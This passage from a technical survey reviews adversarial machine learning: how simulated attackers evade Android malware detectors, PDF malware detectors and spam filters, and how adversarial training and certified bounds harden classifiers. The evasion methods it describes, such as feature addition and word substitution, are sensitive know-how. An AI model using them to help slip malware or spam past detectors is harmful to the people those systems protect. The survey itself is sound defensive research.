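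The strongest simulated attacker knew the detector's weights and could add any feature. It could also remove features from the app's code, but not the permissions and other declarations in its manifest. Against this attacker, the SVM's detection rate fell to 60 per cent after two changed features, and Sec-SVM's did so after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio is 7.5.

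These rates are exact for the attack tested. Each change shifts the score by a fixed amount regardless of the others, so no attacker following the same rules could do better with the same number of changes. The rates don't show how many changes a real attacker could make. After enough changes, the simulated malware had nearly the same features as harmless apps, and then no classifier can tell them apart. Demontis and colleagues attribute this weakness to the choice of features, not the learning algorithm. They argue that it is difficult to alter many features of a real app without breaking it, but their targeted attacks changed lists of features, not working apps.

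They ran one test on real apps altered with a commercial tool that disguises code. Every classifier's detection rate stayed at or above 90 per cent. The tool is meant to protect honest developers' code from copying and wasn't aimed at the detector, so this is weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform against a determined attacker.

Relying only on features that an attacker can't remove didn't work well. A version of Sec-SVM restricted to the manifest detected significantly less unaltered malware than the full version. The restricted version lacked the informative code features, and attackers could still add misleading entries to the manifest.

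### Swapping one feature for another

The number of features an attacker changes may overstate how much the attacker gives up. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik point out that a spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" or an "o" with a zero keeps the message almost intact. Counting changed features treats this swap as two changes, a deletion and an addition. Li and Vorobeychik instead group interchangeable words into equivalence classes, and their cost function assigns zero cost to swaps within a class.

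The attacker in their model starts from the message it would ideally send and looks for the closest variant that the filter accepts. It can test only a limited number of variants, because each test means sending real emails, and it gives up if the closest one it finds is still too far from the ideal. Substitution lets attackers evade the filter while staying much closer to their ideal message, so fewer give up, and a model without substitution underestimates them.

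This matters most for filters that use few features. Designers normally discard weak features to avoid overfitting, but this makes a filter easier to evade because no other feature can stand in for a suspicious word that an attacker replaces. Li and Vorobeychik tested four types of classifier on two email data sets and one of web advertisements. The number of features that minimized the error was usually higher when attackers were evading the filter. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) also report that selecting features can make a classifier less secure. Sparse weights are therefore a poor defense against substitution, as they are against deletion.

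The simpler of Li and Vorobeychik's two proposed remedies merges each equivalence class into a single feature, which records whether any word in the class occurs. Replacing "money" with "cash" then leaves the classifier's input unchanged. Building this invariance into the representation made classifiers significantly harder to evade, but it works only for substitutions the designer has thought of.

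The other remedy is a filter-first game with an $\ell_1$ penalty, so that training balances the benefit of using fewer features against the ease of evasion. Yes-or-no variables represent each attacker's choice among possible messages, which makes the problem a non-convex mixed-integer program. To make it manageable, Li and Vorobeychik group the attackers into 100 clusters and add possible attacks one at a time, as the list-based algorithm of Teo and colleagues does. The method reaches only a local optimum, so it loses the earlier guarantee of finding the best classifier, but they report that it significantly outperforms the best earlier methods.

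### Feature vectors and working files

The features of a malicious program can't all change independently. Inserting an object into a PDF file, for instance, also makes the file larger. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, explain that a limit on the size of the change is both too strict and too loose. An attacker can pad a file with large amounts of inactive content without affecting what it does, while deleting a single script tag may disable the attack.

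They measured how much this matters for four SVM-based detectors of malicious PDF files. Two use structural features, 6,087 and 961 of them, that record which paths exist in the document. The other two use 135 features of the file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. The main attack used an existing research tool that alters real files and checks in an isolated environment that they still do harm.

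Some of these SVMs are nonlinear, so an exact formula for the worst case isn't available. Tong and colleagues instead used retraining. They attacked every malicious training example, added the successful evasions to the training set, and trained again, repeating this until no new evasions appeared or a fixed number of rounds had passed. They trained each detector once against attacks on feature vectors and once against real altered files, then attacked both versions with real altered files.

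Training against the altered files protected all four detectors, but training against feature vectors protected only the two based on content, not the two based on structure. The same mathematical model of the attacker was therefore adequate for some features and inadequate for others, and a designer can't tell which from accuracy on unaltered files.

Tong and colleagues solved this by identifying conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without disabling the malicious behavior. Once they barred the simulated attacker from changing these features, training against feature vectors also became effective for the structure-based detectors. Standard statistical methods did not find the conserved features, because a feature can be necessary for an attack without being the best indicator of one. This is a further reason to doubt the feature values of Dekel and colleagues,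 who treated informative features as hard to change.

Conserved features would be easy to add to the exact methods for linear classifiers. For FDROP, the adversary would delete the $K$ largest contributions among the other features. For a norm ball, the dual norm would cover only the weights of the features that can change. Training would stay convex, and the classifier could safely give conserved features more weight. Demontis and colleagues similarly suggest wider weight bounds in Sec-SVM for features that are harder to manipulate, but note that identifying such features may be very difficult.

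Tong and colleagues then tested the detectors against other attacks on real files. The detectors trained against the one research tool were fragile, but those trained against feature vectors with the conserved features fixed withstood all the attacks, including some that altered the conserved features. This is the best evidence for uncertainty sets in this setting. A real tool searches only some of the possible changes, and a detector trained on its output can learn patterns specific to that tool. A mathematical model of an attacker is unrealistic in detail but covers more of the possible changes.

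### Old data and attackers who cannot respond

None of these tests involved an attacker trying to get past the tested classifier while it was in use. The provider's mail contained real spam, but the spammers wrote it to get past the filters of 2007 to 2010, not the ones Brückner and colleagues trained years later. Legitimate mail also changed as people and topics came and went. The tests on later mail are therefore good evidence that game-based training helps a small filter stay accurate over time, but weaker evidence that the filter would withstand spammers who could probe it.

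Simulated attacks do respond to the classifier, and against a linear one they can be the best possible, but only within rules a researcher chose. They can show that one classifier is harder to evade than another under the same limits, but not how much time or money evasion takes. Changing fifteen features is a real obstacle for an attacker who has to edit an app by hand, but a very small one if a program can make the changes and check that the app still runs. Demontis and colleagues based their argument about difficulty on the Android apps and tools of their time, so that part of their case is the most likely to be out of date.

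Tests on altered files that still work come closest to a real attack, but the results for PDF detectors show that even these tests can mislead when one tool produces all the files. The comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the detection rates. A designer can reasonably conclude that spreading weight over many features makes evasion harder, but a detector that catches 60 per cent of simulated malware may not catch 60 per cent of what attackers send next year.

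## What did these methods anticipate in adversarial training, and where did they stop scaling?

Neural networks compute their scores in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, often the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and others reported that barely visible changes to images could make accurate networks misclassify them. Researchers who tried to fix this arrived at the same minimax problem as the earlier work on linear classifiers.

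### An attack that is exact for linear classifiers

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, propose a fast attack that computes the slope of the loss with respect to each feature and moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde x = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L\bigr).$$

For a network this is only an approximation. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with logistic loss, it is the best possible attack, because the slope for feature $j$ always has the sign of $-y\,w_j$. Training on the attacked inputs then minimizes the average of

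$$\log\bigl(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)}\bigr),$$

where $b$ is the bias. This is the worst-case margin for an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, placed inside the logistic loss. (The paper puts the label in front of the whole exponent. That is correct for $y=+1$, but for $y=-1$ it would make the attack lower the loss.)

The $\ell_1$ term in adversarial training, unlike an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty, fades once an example has a large margin. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST digits by training a network against attacks of $\varepsilon=0.25$, but an $\ell_1$ penalty on the network's first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and left the training error above 5 per cent.

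Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear case to argue that networks fail under attack because they behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas others had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. If the weights of a linear classifier have average size $m$, the attack changes the score of an input with $n$ features by $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of features even though no feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$. A logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original images and 99 per cent after an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

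"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trained a network to minimize the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked inputs. This reduced its error under the fast attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with errors of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent for two kinds of noise. The comparison of MCF with FDROP did not include this test of whether training on random corruption protects against a deliberate attack.

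### The same loop around a neural network

In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) wrote out the minimax problem for networks, with an uncertainty set around each training example. Their algorithm alternates one step that changes each input to raise the loss with one step that updates the weights to lower it, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary training. The shape of the uncertainty set has the same effect as in the linear case, except that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input replaces the weights. An $\ell_1$ adversary therefore concentrates its change on the pixel where the loss is steepest. Changing that one pixel was sometimes enough to make a network misclassify a digit.

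Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, strengthened the adversary. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the uncertainty set and takes many small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\bigl(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted input. Training then computes the ordinary gradient for the weights at the attacked input.

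Teo and colleagues ran the same loop in 2007 for any set of transformations. For linear classifiers, the rule for subgradients of a maximum justifies taking the gradient at the worst input. Mądry and colleagues rely on a related result, Danskin's theorem, but acknowledge that its conditions don't hold exactly, because ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In both linear classifiers and networks, if several changes are equally damaging, a step computed from one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Such steps still lead to the optimum in the long run if the loss is convex, but a network's loss isn't convex in its weights.

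### Borrowed ideas and rediscovered ones

The reference lists show which parts of the earlier work the neural network papers cite. The table includes *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), which later applied convex duality to neural networks.

| Work | Robust optimization cited | Earlier robust classifiers cited |
|---|---|---|
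| Goodfellow and colleagues | none | none |
| Shaham and colleagues | Ben-Tal and colleagues; Bertsimas and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, on SVMs and on the lasso |
| Mądry and colleagues | Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onward; Ben-Tal and colleagues | a 2016 thesis by MohamadAli Torkamani on robust large-margin methods |
| Wong and Kolter | Ben-Tal and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, on SVMs |

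The minimax objective and the idea of an uncertainty set in adversarial training therefore came from robust optimization, partly through the theorem that links SVMs with regularization. None of the four papers cites FDROP, the method of Dekel and colleagues, or the worst-transformation algorithm of Teo and colleagues, so the $\ell_1$ term and the training loop look like rediscoveries, although the researchers may have read the earlier work without citing it. Goodfellow and colleagues were one citation away from FDROP, because they cite the dropout paper by Srivastava and colleagues, which describes FDROP as the adversarial alternative to dropout. Wong and Kolter note in a footnote that the $\ell_1$ result was already well known in robust optimization.

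### The price in clean accuracy

Making a linear classifier robust to $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs when the features differ in strength. In the first experiments with neural networks, this loss did not seem to occur.

| Work | Data | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
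| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST | one step | 99.1% | 99.2% | 82.1% |
| Shaham and colleagues | MNIST | one step | 99.1% | 99.3% | 80.0% |
| Shaham and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | one step | 90.8% | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 40 steps | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 7 steps | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. The figures in the last column are not comparable between papers because Shaham and colleagues tested on images altered to fool the original network, which is an easy test for a retrained one, while Mądry and colleagues attacked the trained network itself.

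The gains in clean accuracy came from weak attacks, which act as mild regularization, much as FDROP improved a spam filter on mail with no missing features. The loss of 8 points on CIFAR-10 came with an attack strong enough to remove information the network had been using. *VanillaBench* (2026) still found a substantial loss of clean accuracy when it compared later robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. Some robust models matched the ordinary reference model, but only for Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10. A Euclidean adversary also causes no loss of accuracy in the model with normal noise, but the CIFAR-10 result may be due more to the size of the attacks than to their shape. The Euclidean limit was 0.5, while a shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of an image has a Euclidean length of 1.74.

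### Computation stopped being the obstacle for linear models

The early methods solved quadratic, linear and cone programs that grew quickly with the data, but bundle and stochastic methods removed that limit. Attacking a linear classifier takes about as much work as computing its score, or at most as much as a sort, so robust training can handle any dataset that ordinary training can.

Training a neural network against a seven-step attack takes eight gradient computations per weight update instead of one. A single-step attack would be much faster, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against large one-step attacks learned to resist only those attacks and had no robustness to PGD. Researchers call the sudden onset of this failure during training catastrophic overfitting. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest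 fast training setup still collapses in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and a network of moderate size kept 50.45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

A linear classifier can't fail in this way, because one step already finds the worst input.

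### The worst input no longer has a formula

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose the correct label is $+1$ and the margin is

$$m(x)=2+2\max(0,x)-\max(0,x+1).$$

The input is $x=1$, and the adversary may move it by up to 3, to anywhere from $-2$ to 4. The margin is 2 at $x=1$, falls to 1 at $x=0$, returns to 2 at $x=-1$ and stays there for all smaller values. The worst-case margin is therefore 1.

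The fast attack computes a slope of 1 at the starting point and moves the full distance to $x=-2$, where the margin is 2. This wrongly suggests that the adversary can do no harm. PGD with steps of 0.5 finds the low point at 0, unless its random start is below $-1$, where the slope is zero and the search never moves.

Computing the worst change exactly is intractable for networks in general, and the same difficulty had arisen with kernel classifiers. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the uncertainty set, but with very similar losses and no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks won't find anything much worse, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out rare, isolated inputs with a much higher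 loss.

An imperfect attack also affects training. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argue in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The gap is largest where the attack fails, so training can drift toward weights that defeat the attack without being robust, such as those of the small network above. Catastrophic overfitting fits this description. The objection doesn't apply to linear classifiers, because the attack gives the exact worst case.

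### What a linear model cannot learn

To withstand shifts of $\varepsilon$ in every feature, a linear classifier needs a margin above $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ on each example, and for many image tasks no weights achieve that. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere, can't stay constant near each training point while giving different points different outputs. A network with enough units in a hidden layer can.

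Mądry and colleagues tested how much capacity a network needs to be robust. On MNIST they started with a network of two convolutional layers (layers that apply small filters across the image), with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled its size and trained each version separately on clean images, against the fast attack, and against PGD with $\varepsilon=0.3$. The smallest networks learned to classify digits when trained on clean images, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. As capacity increased, the worst-case loss after training fell steadily. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide and again found that capacity helped.

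Some convex classifiers, including those of Zhou and colleagues and of Maggioni and Spinelli, had collapsed in the same way when the assumed adversary was too strong. In each case the minimax solution was to stop classifying, because no classifier the model could represent would withstand the adversary. The designer of a linear model can only assume a weaker adversary or find better features, while the designer of a network can also add capacity.

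However, more capacity doesn't help once an adversary can change each pixel by half its range, because the adversary can then turn every image into the same uniform gray, which no classifier can label.

Kernels also add capacity, and some kernel classifiers beat small adversarially trained networks, but they lose accuracy on harder images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a shallow network of Gaussian units, which resembles a simple kernel classifier. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. They also tried to train deeper versions, but every one nonlinear enough to resist attacks fitted the training data badly.

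These methods were also limited by their uncertainty sets. A designer can define the deletion or misspelling of a word because each feature has a meaning, but nobody can list every change to a photograph that leaves its subject recognizable. Learned features reduced the need for such lists in ordinary classification, but adversarial training still depends on them, and the usual choice for images is a norm ball. Wong and Kolter point to attacks outside any such ball, including specially made glasses that defeated face recognition and simple rotations that fooled image networks. Mądry and colleagues also call for better measures of which images look alike to people. Work on networks has made little progress on this problem beyond the hand-written sets of the linear methods.

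### Duality returns as a bound

Wong and Kolter compute a guarantee that covers every allowed input instead of searching for the worst one. They let the adversary choose the outputs of the hidden units as well as the input, within limits that the real network always satisfies. This makes the adversary stronger, so a margin that stays positive against it stays positive for any allowed input to the real network.

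Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ can lie anywhere between $\ell<0$ and $u>0$. The true output is $h=\max(0,z)$. The relaxed adversary may choose any $h$ with

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

The third constraint is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Because all three constraints are linear, the adversary's problem is again a linear program and has a dual. FDROP used duality in the same way. Every threshold $z_i$ gave a valid bound on the damage, so training could choose the thresholds together with the weights.

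In the small network, the inputs to the hidden units range over $[-2,4]$ and $[-1,5]$. The second unit lowers the margin, so the adversary wants its output large, and the straight line limits it to $\tfrac56(x+2)$. The first unit raises the margin, so the adversary wants its output small, but it can't go below $\alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Together these limits give

$$m(x)\ \ge\ 2+2\alpha x-\tfrac56(x+2)\;=\;\tfrac13+\bigl(2\alpha-\tfrac56\bigr)x .$$

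The right side is linear in $x$, so by the formula for linear classifiers, its worst value is its value at $x=1$ minus 3 times the absolute value of the weight. Every $\alpha$ gives a valid guarantee, and the best choice, $\alpha=5/12$, makes the weight zero and guarantees a margin of 0.33.

| Method | Worst-case margin it reports |
|---|---|
| Fast attack | 2 |
| PGD, after a good start | 1 |
| True value | 1 |
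| Duality bound, best $\alpha$ | 0.33 |
| Duality bound, fixed $\alpha=2/3$ | −0.67 |

FDROP's best threshold gave the exact damage, but here even the best $\alpha$ overstates it. The second unit's real output at $x=0$ is 1, but the relaxed adversary can set it to 1.67.

Wong and Kolter use the fixed value $\alpha = u/(u-\ell)$, here $4/6$, instead of searching for the best $\alpha$, because one backward pass through a slightly modified network then gives the bound. In this example, the fixed value gives a bound too loose to prove the input safe. For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, their bound for a network of any depth contains the term $-\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$, where $\hat\nu_1$ is the result of the backward pass. With no hidden layers, $\hat\nu_1$ is the weight vector up to its sign, and the bound is the exact worst-case margin. For adversaries bounded in other norms, the dual norm replaces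 the $\ell_1$ norm, as it does for linear classifiers.

Training minimizes the loss at this bound. That problem isn't convex, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another, but the guarantee holds for whatever weights training reaches. On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.1$, a network with two convolutional layers had an ordinary error of 1.80 per cent and a robust error of at most 5.82 per cent. PGD caused errors on 4.11 per cent of images, so the true robust error is between 4.11 and 5.82 per cent. For an ordinarily trained network the bound was 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. This suggests that training on the bound makes networks easier to certify as well as more robust.

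On a harder dataset of clothing images, robust training raised the error on clean images from 9.36 to 21.73 per cent, and the bound on robust error was 34.53 per cent. Training on MNIST took about five hours, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training, mainly because computing the limits $\ell$ and $u$ takes a pass through the network for every input feature. Wong and Kolter called this completely infeasible for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs.

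### Semidefinite bounds

Raghunathan and colleagues start from the exact $\ell_1$ formula for linear classifiers. For a network, they show that an $\ell_\infty$ attack changes the margin by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient anywhere in the uncertainty set. With one hidden layer, the gradient depends only on which hidden units are active, so they let the adversary switch each unit on or off freely. The resulting problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard task of dividing a graph into two parts. As in a standard approximation for MAXCUT, they replace products of unknowns with entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, which gives a convex semidefinite program.

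Training optimizes the dual variables of this program together with the weights, the same merging step that FDROP uses. The bound depends only on the weights, so it is computed once for the whole network, not for each input. That makes it fast but loose. In the small network, the bound on the damage is 6 or more, while the true damage is 1, because the bound allows the first unit to be active while the second is not, which would require $x>0$ and $x<-1$ at once.

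On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.1$, Raghunathan and colleagues' method gave a network with 4.2 per cent ordinary error and at most 35 per cent robust error. Wong and Kolter's robust error was much lower, at 5.82 per cent, but they used a deeper, convolutional network. On the smaller networks that Raghunathan and colleagues used, Wong and Kolter's method had lower robust error and higher ordinary error. A second paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), extended the approach to ReLU networks of any depth. Its relaxation was tighter than earlier ones and gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained with it in mind.

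### Convex training of a whole network

With both of these bounds, the training problem remains nonconvex. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) builds on a result by Pilanci and Ergen to make the whole problem convex for networks with one hidden layer. On a fixed training set, each hidden unit is active for some examples and inactive for the rest, and there are only finitely many such patterns. Within one pattern the unit is linear, so the convex program gives every pattern its own weight vectors and adds linear constraints that keep each vector consistent with its pattern. If the network is wide enough, the program has the same optimal value as the original training problem.

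Against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, a pattern must hold for every permitted change to the data. This adds the familiar term to each constraint. If a unit with weight vector $v$ is active on example $x_i$, for instance, then

$$v\cdot x_i\ \ge\ \varepsilon\|v\|_1 .$$

For the hinge loss, the adversary's best move again has a formula, and the result is an ordinary convex program. This program only gives an upper bound on the true minimax problem, because it excludes networks whose units switch on or off within an uncertainty set. It would exclude the small network above, whose units both switch this way, even though that network's worst-case margin is 1.

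The main obstacle is the number of patterns, which has a theoretical limit of about $10^{156}$ for 600 examples with 147 features. Bai and colleagues therefore sample a few patterns at random. They tested adversarial training on 600 images of birds and ships from CIFAR-10, reduced to 147 features, with 36 sampled patterns and at most 72 hidden units. The convex method was more accurate than gradient-based adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, and it reached a lower training objective even though it was minimizing an upper bound. Under PGD on the same images, Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation was 58.65 per cent accurate and the semidefinite method 40.45 per cent, both below the convex method.

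This is a fair demonstration that gradient training can miss good solutions on a small problem. It is less clear whether reaching the global optimum matters much. In a test without an adversary, on about 11,800 digits, a general convex solver took over four hours and reached a far lower training loss than the other methods, but only 70.99 per cent test accuracy. An approximate algorithm for the same problem stopped after ten iterations and 13 minutes with 98.90 per cent, and ordinary gradient training reached 98.86 per cent in 74 seconds. Bai and colleagues attribute the solver's poor result to overfitting.

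### How large a network can carry a guarantee?

Training with convex relaxations still uses small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer convolutional network, as is common in recent work. It tests $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limits of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

Much larger networks can be certified if the designer limits how fast the score can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes ten years of work on this approach, which certifies an input with a single pass through the network. The Lipschitz constant $K$ of a network is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. An input with margin $m$ is safe against every Euclidean change shorter than $m/K$. This bound requires no relaxation of the hidden units, and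 for a linear classifier, where $K$ is $\|w\|_2$, it is the dual-norm bound again.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on $K$, but it can be very loose. In the small network it gives $\sqrt2\times\sqrt5\approx3.2$ over the range the adversary can reach, where the steepest slope is only 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the bound tight by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing any lengths, and by keeping them orthogonal during training. Its models have one to two billion parameters, while earlier systems mostly had at most 32 million.

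| Data | Parameters | Euclidean limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, extra generated images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly under any change within the limit. No future attack within that limit can lower it. But the limits are small. A Euclidean change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.65/255, less than one step of an 8-bit color scale. The usual $\ell_\infty$ attack can move each value by 8/255.

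### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 now

Adversarial training without a guarantee still gives the best results against that larger attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21 to 70.69 per cent at 8/255. The top model, which it calls state of the art, dates from 2023. *VanillaBench* gives a lower range of 27 to 64 per cent, with clean accuracies of 82 to 94 per cent, so the best figure depends on which models and tests a survey includes. Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8 per cent in 2017 against a weaker attack. The best figure has therefore risen by roughly 20 to 25 points in nine years, and the best networks still misclassify about three in ten images when each pixel can change by up to 8/255. These figures come from running attacks, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.
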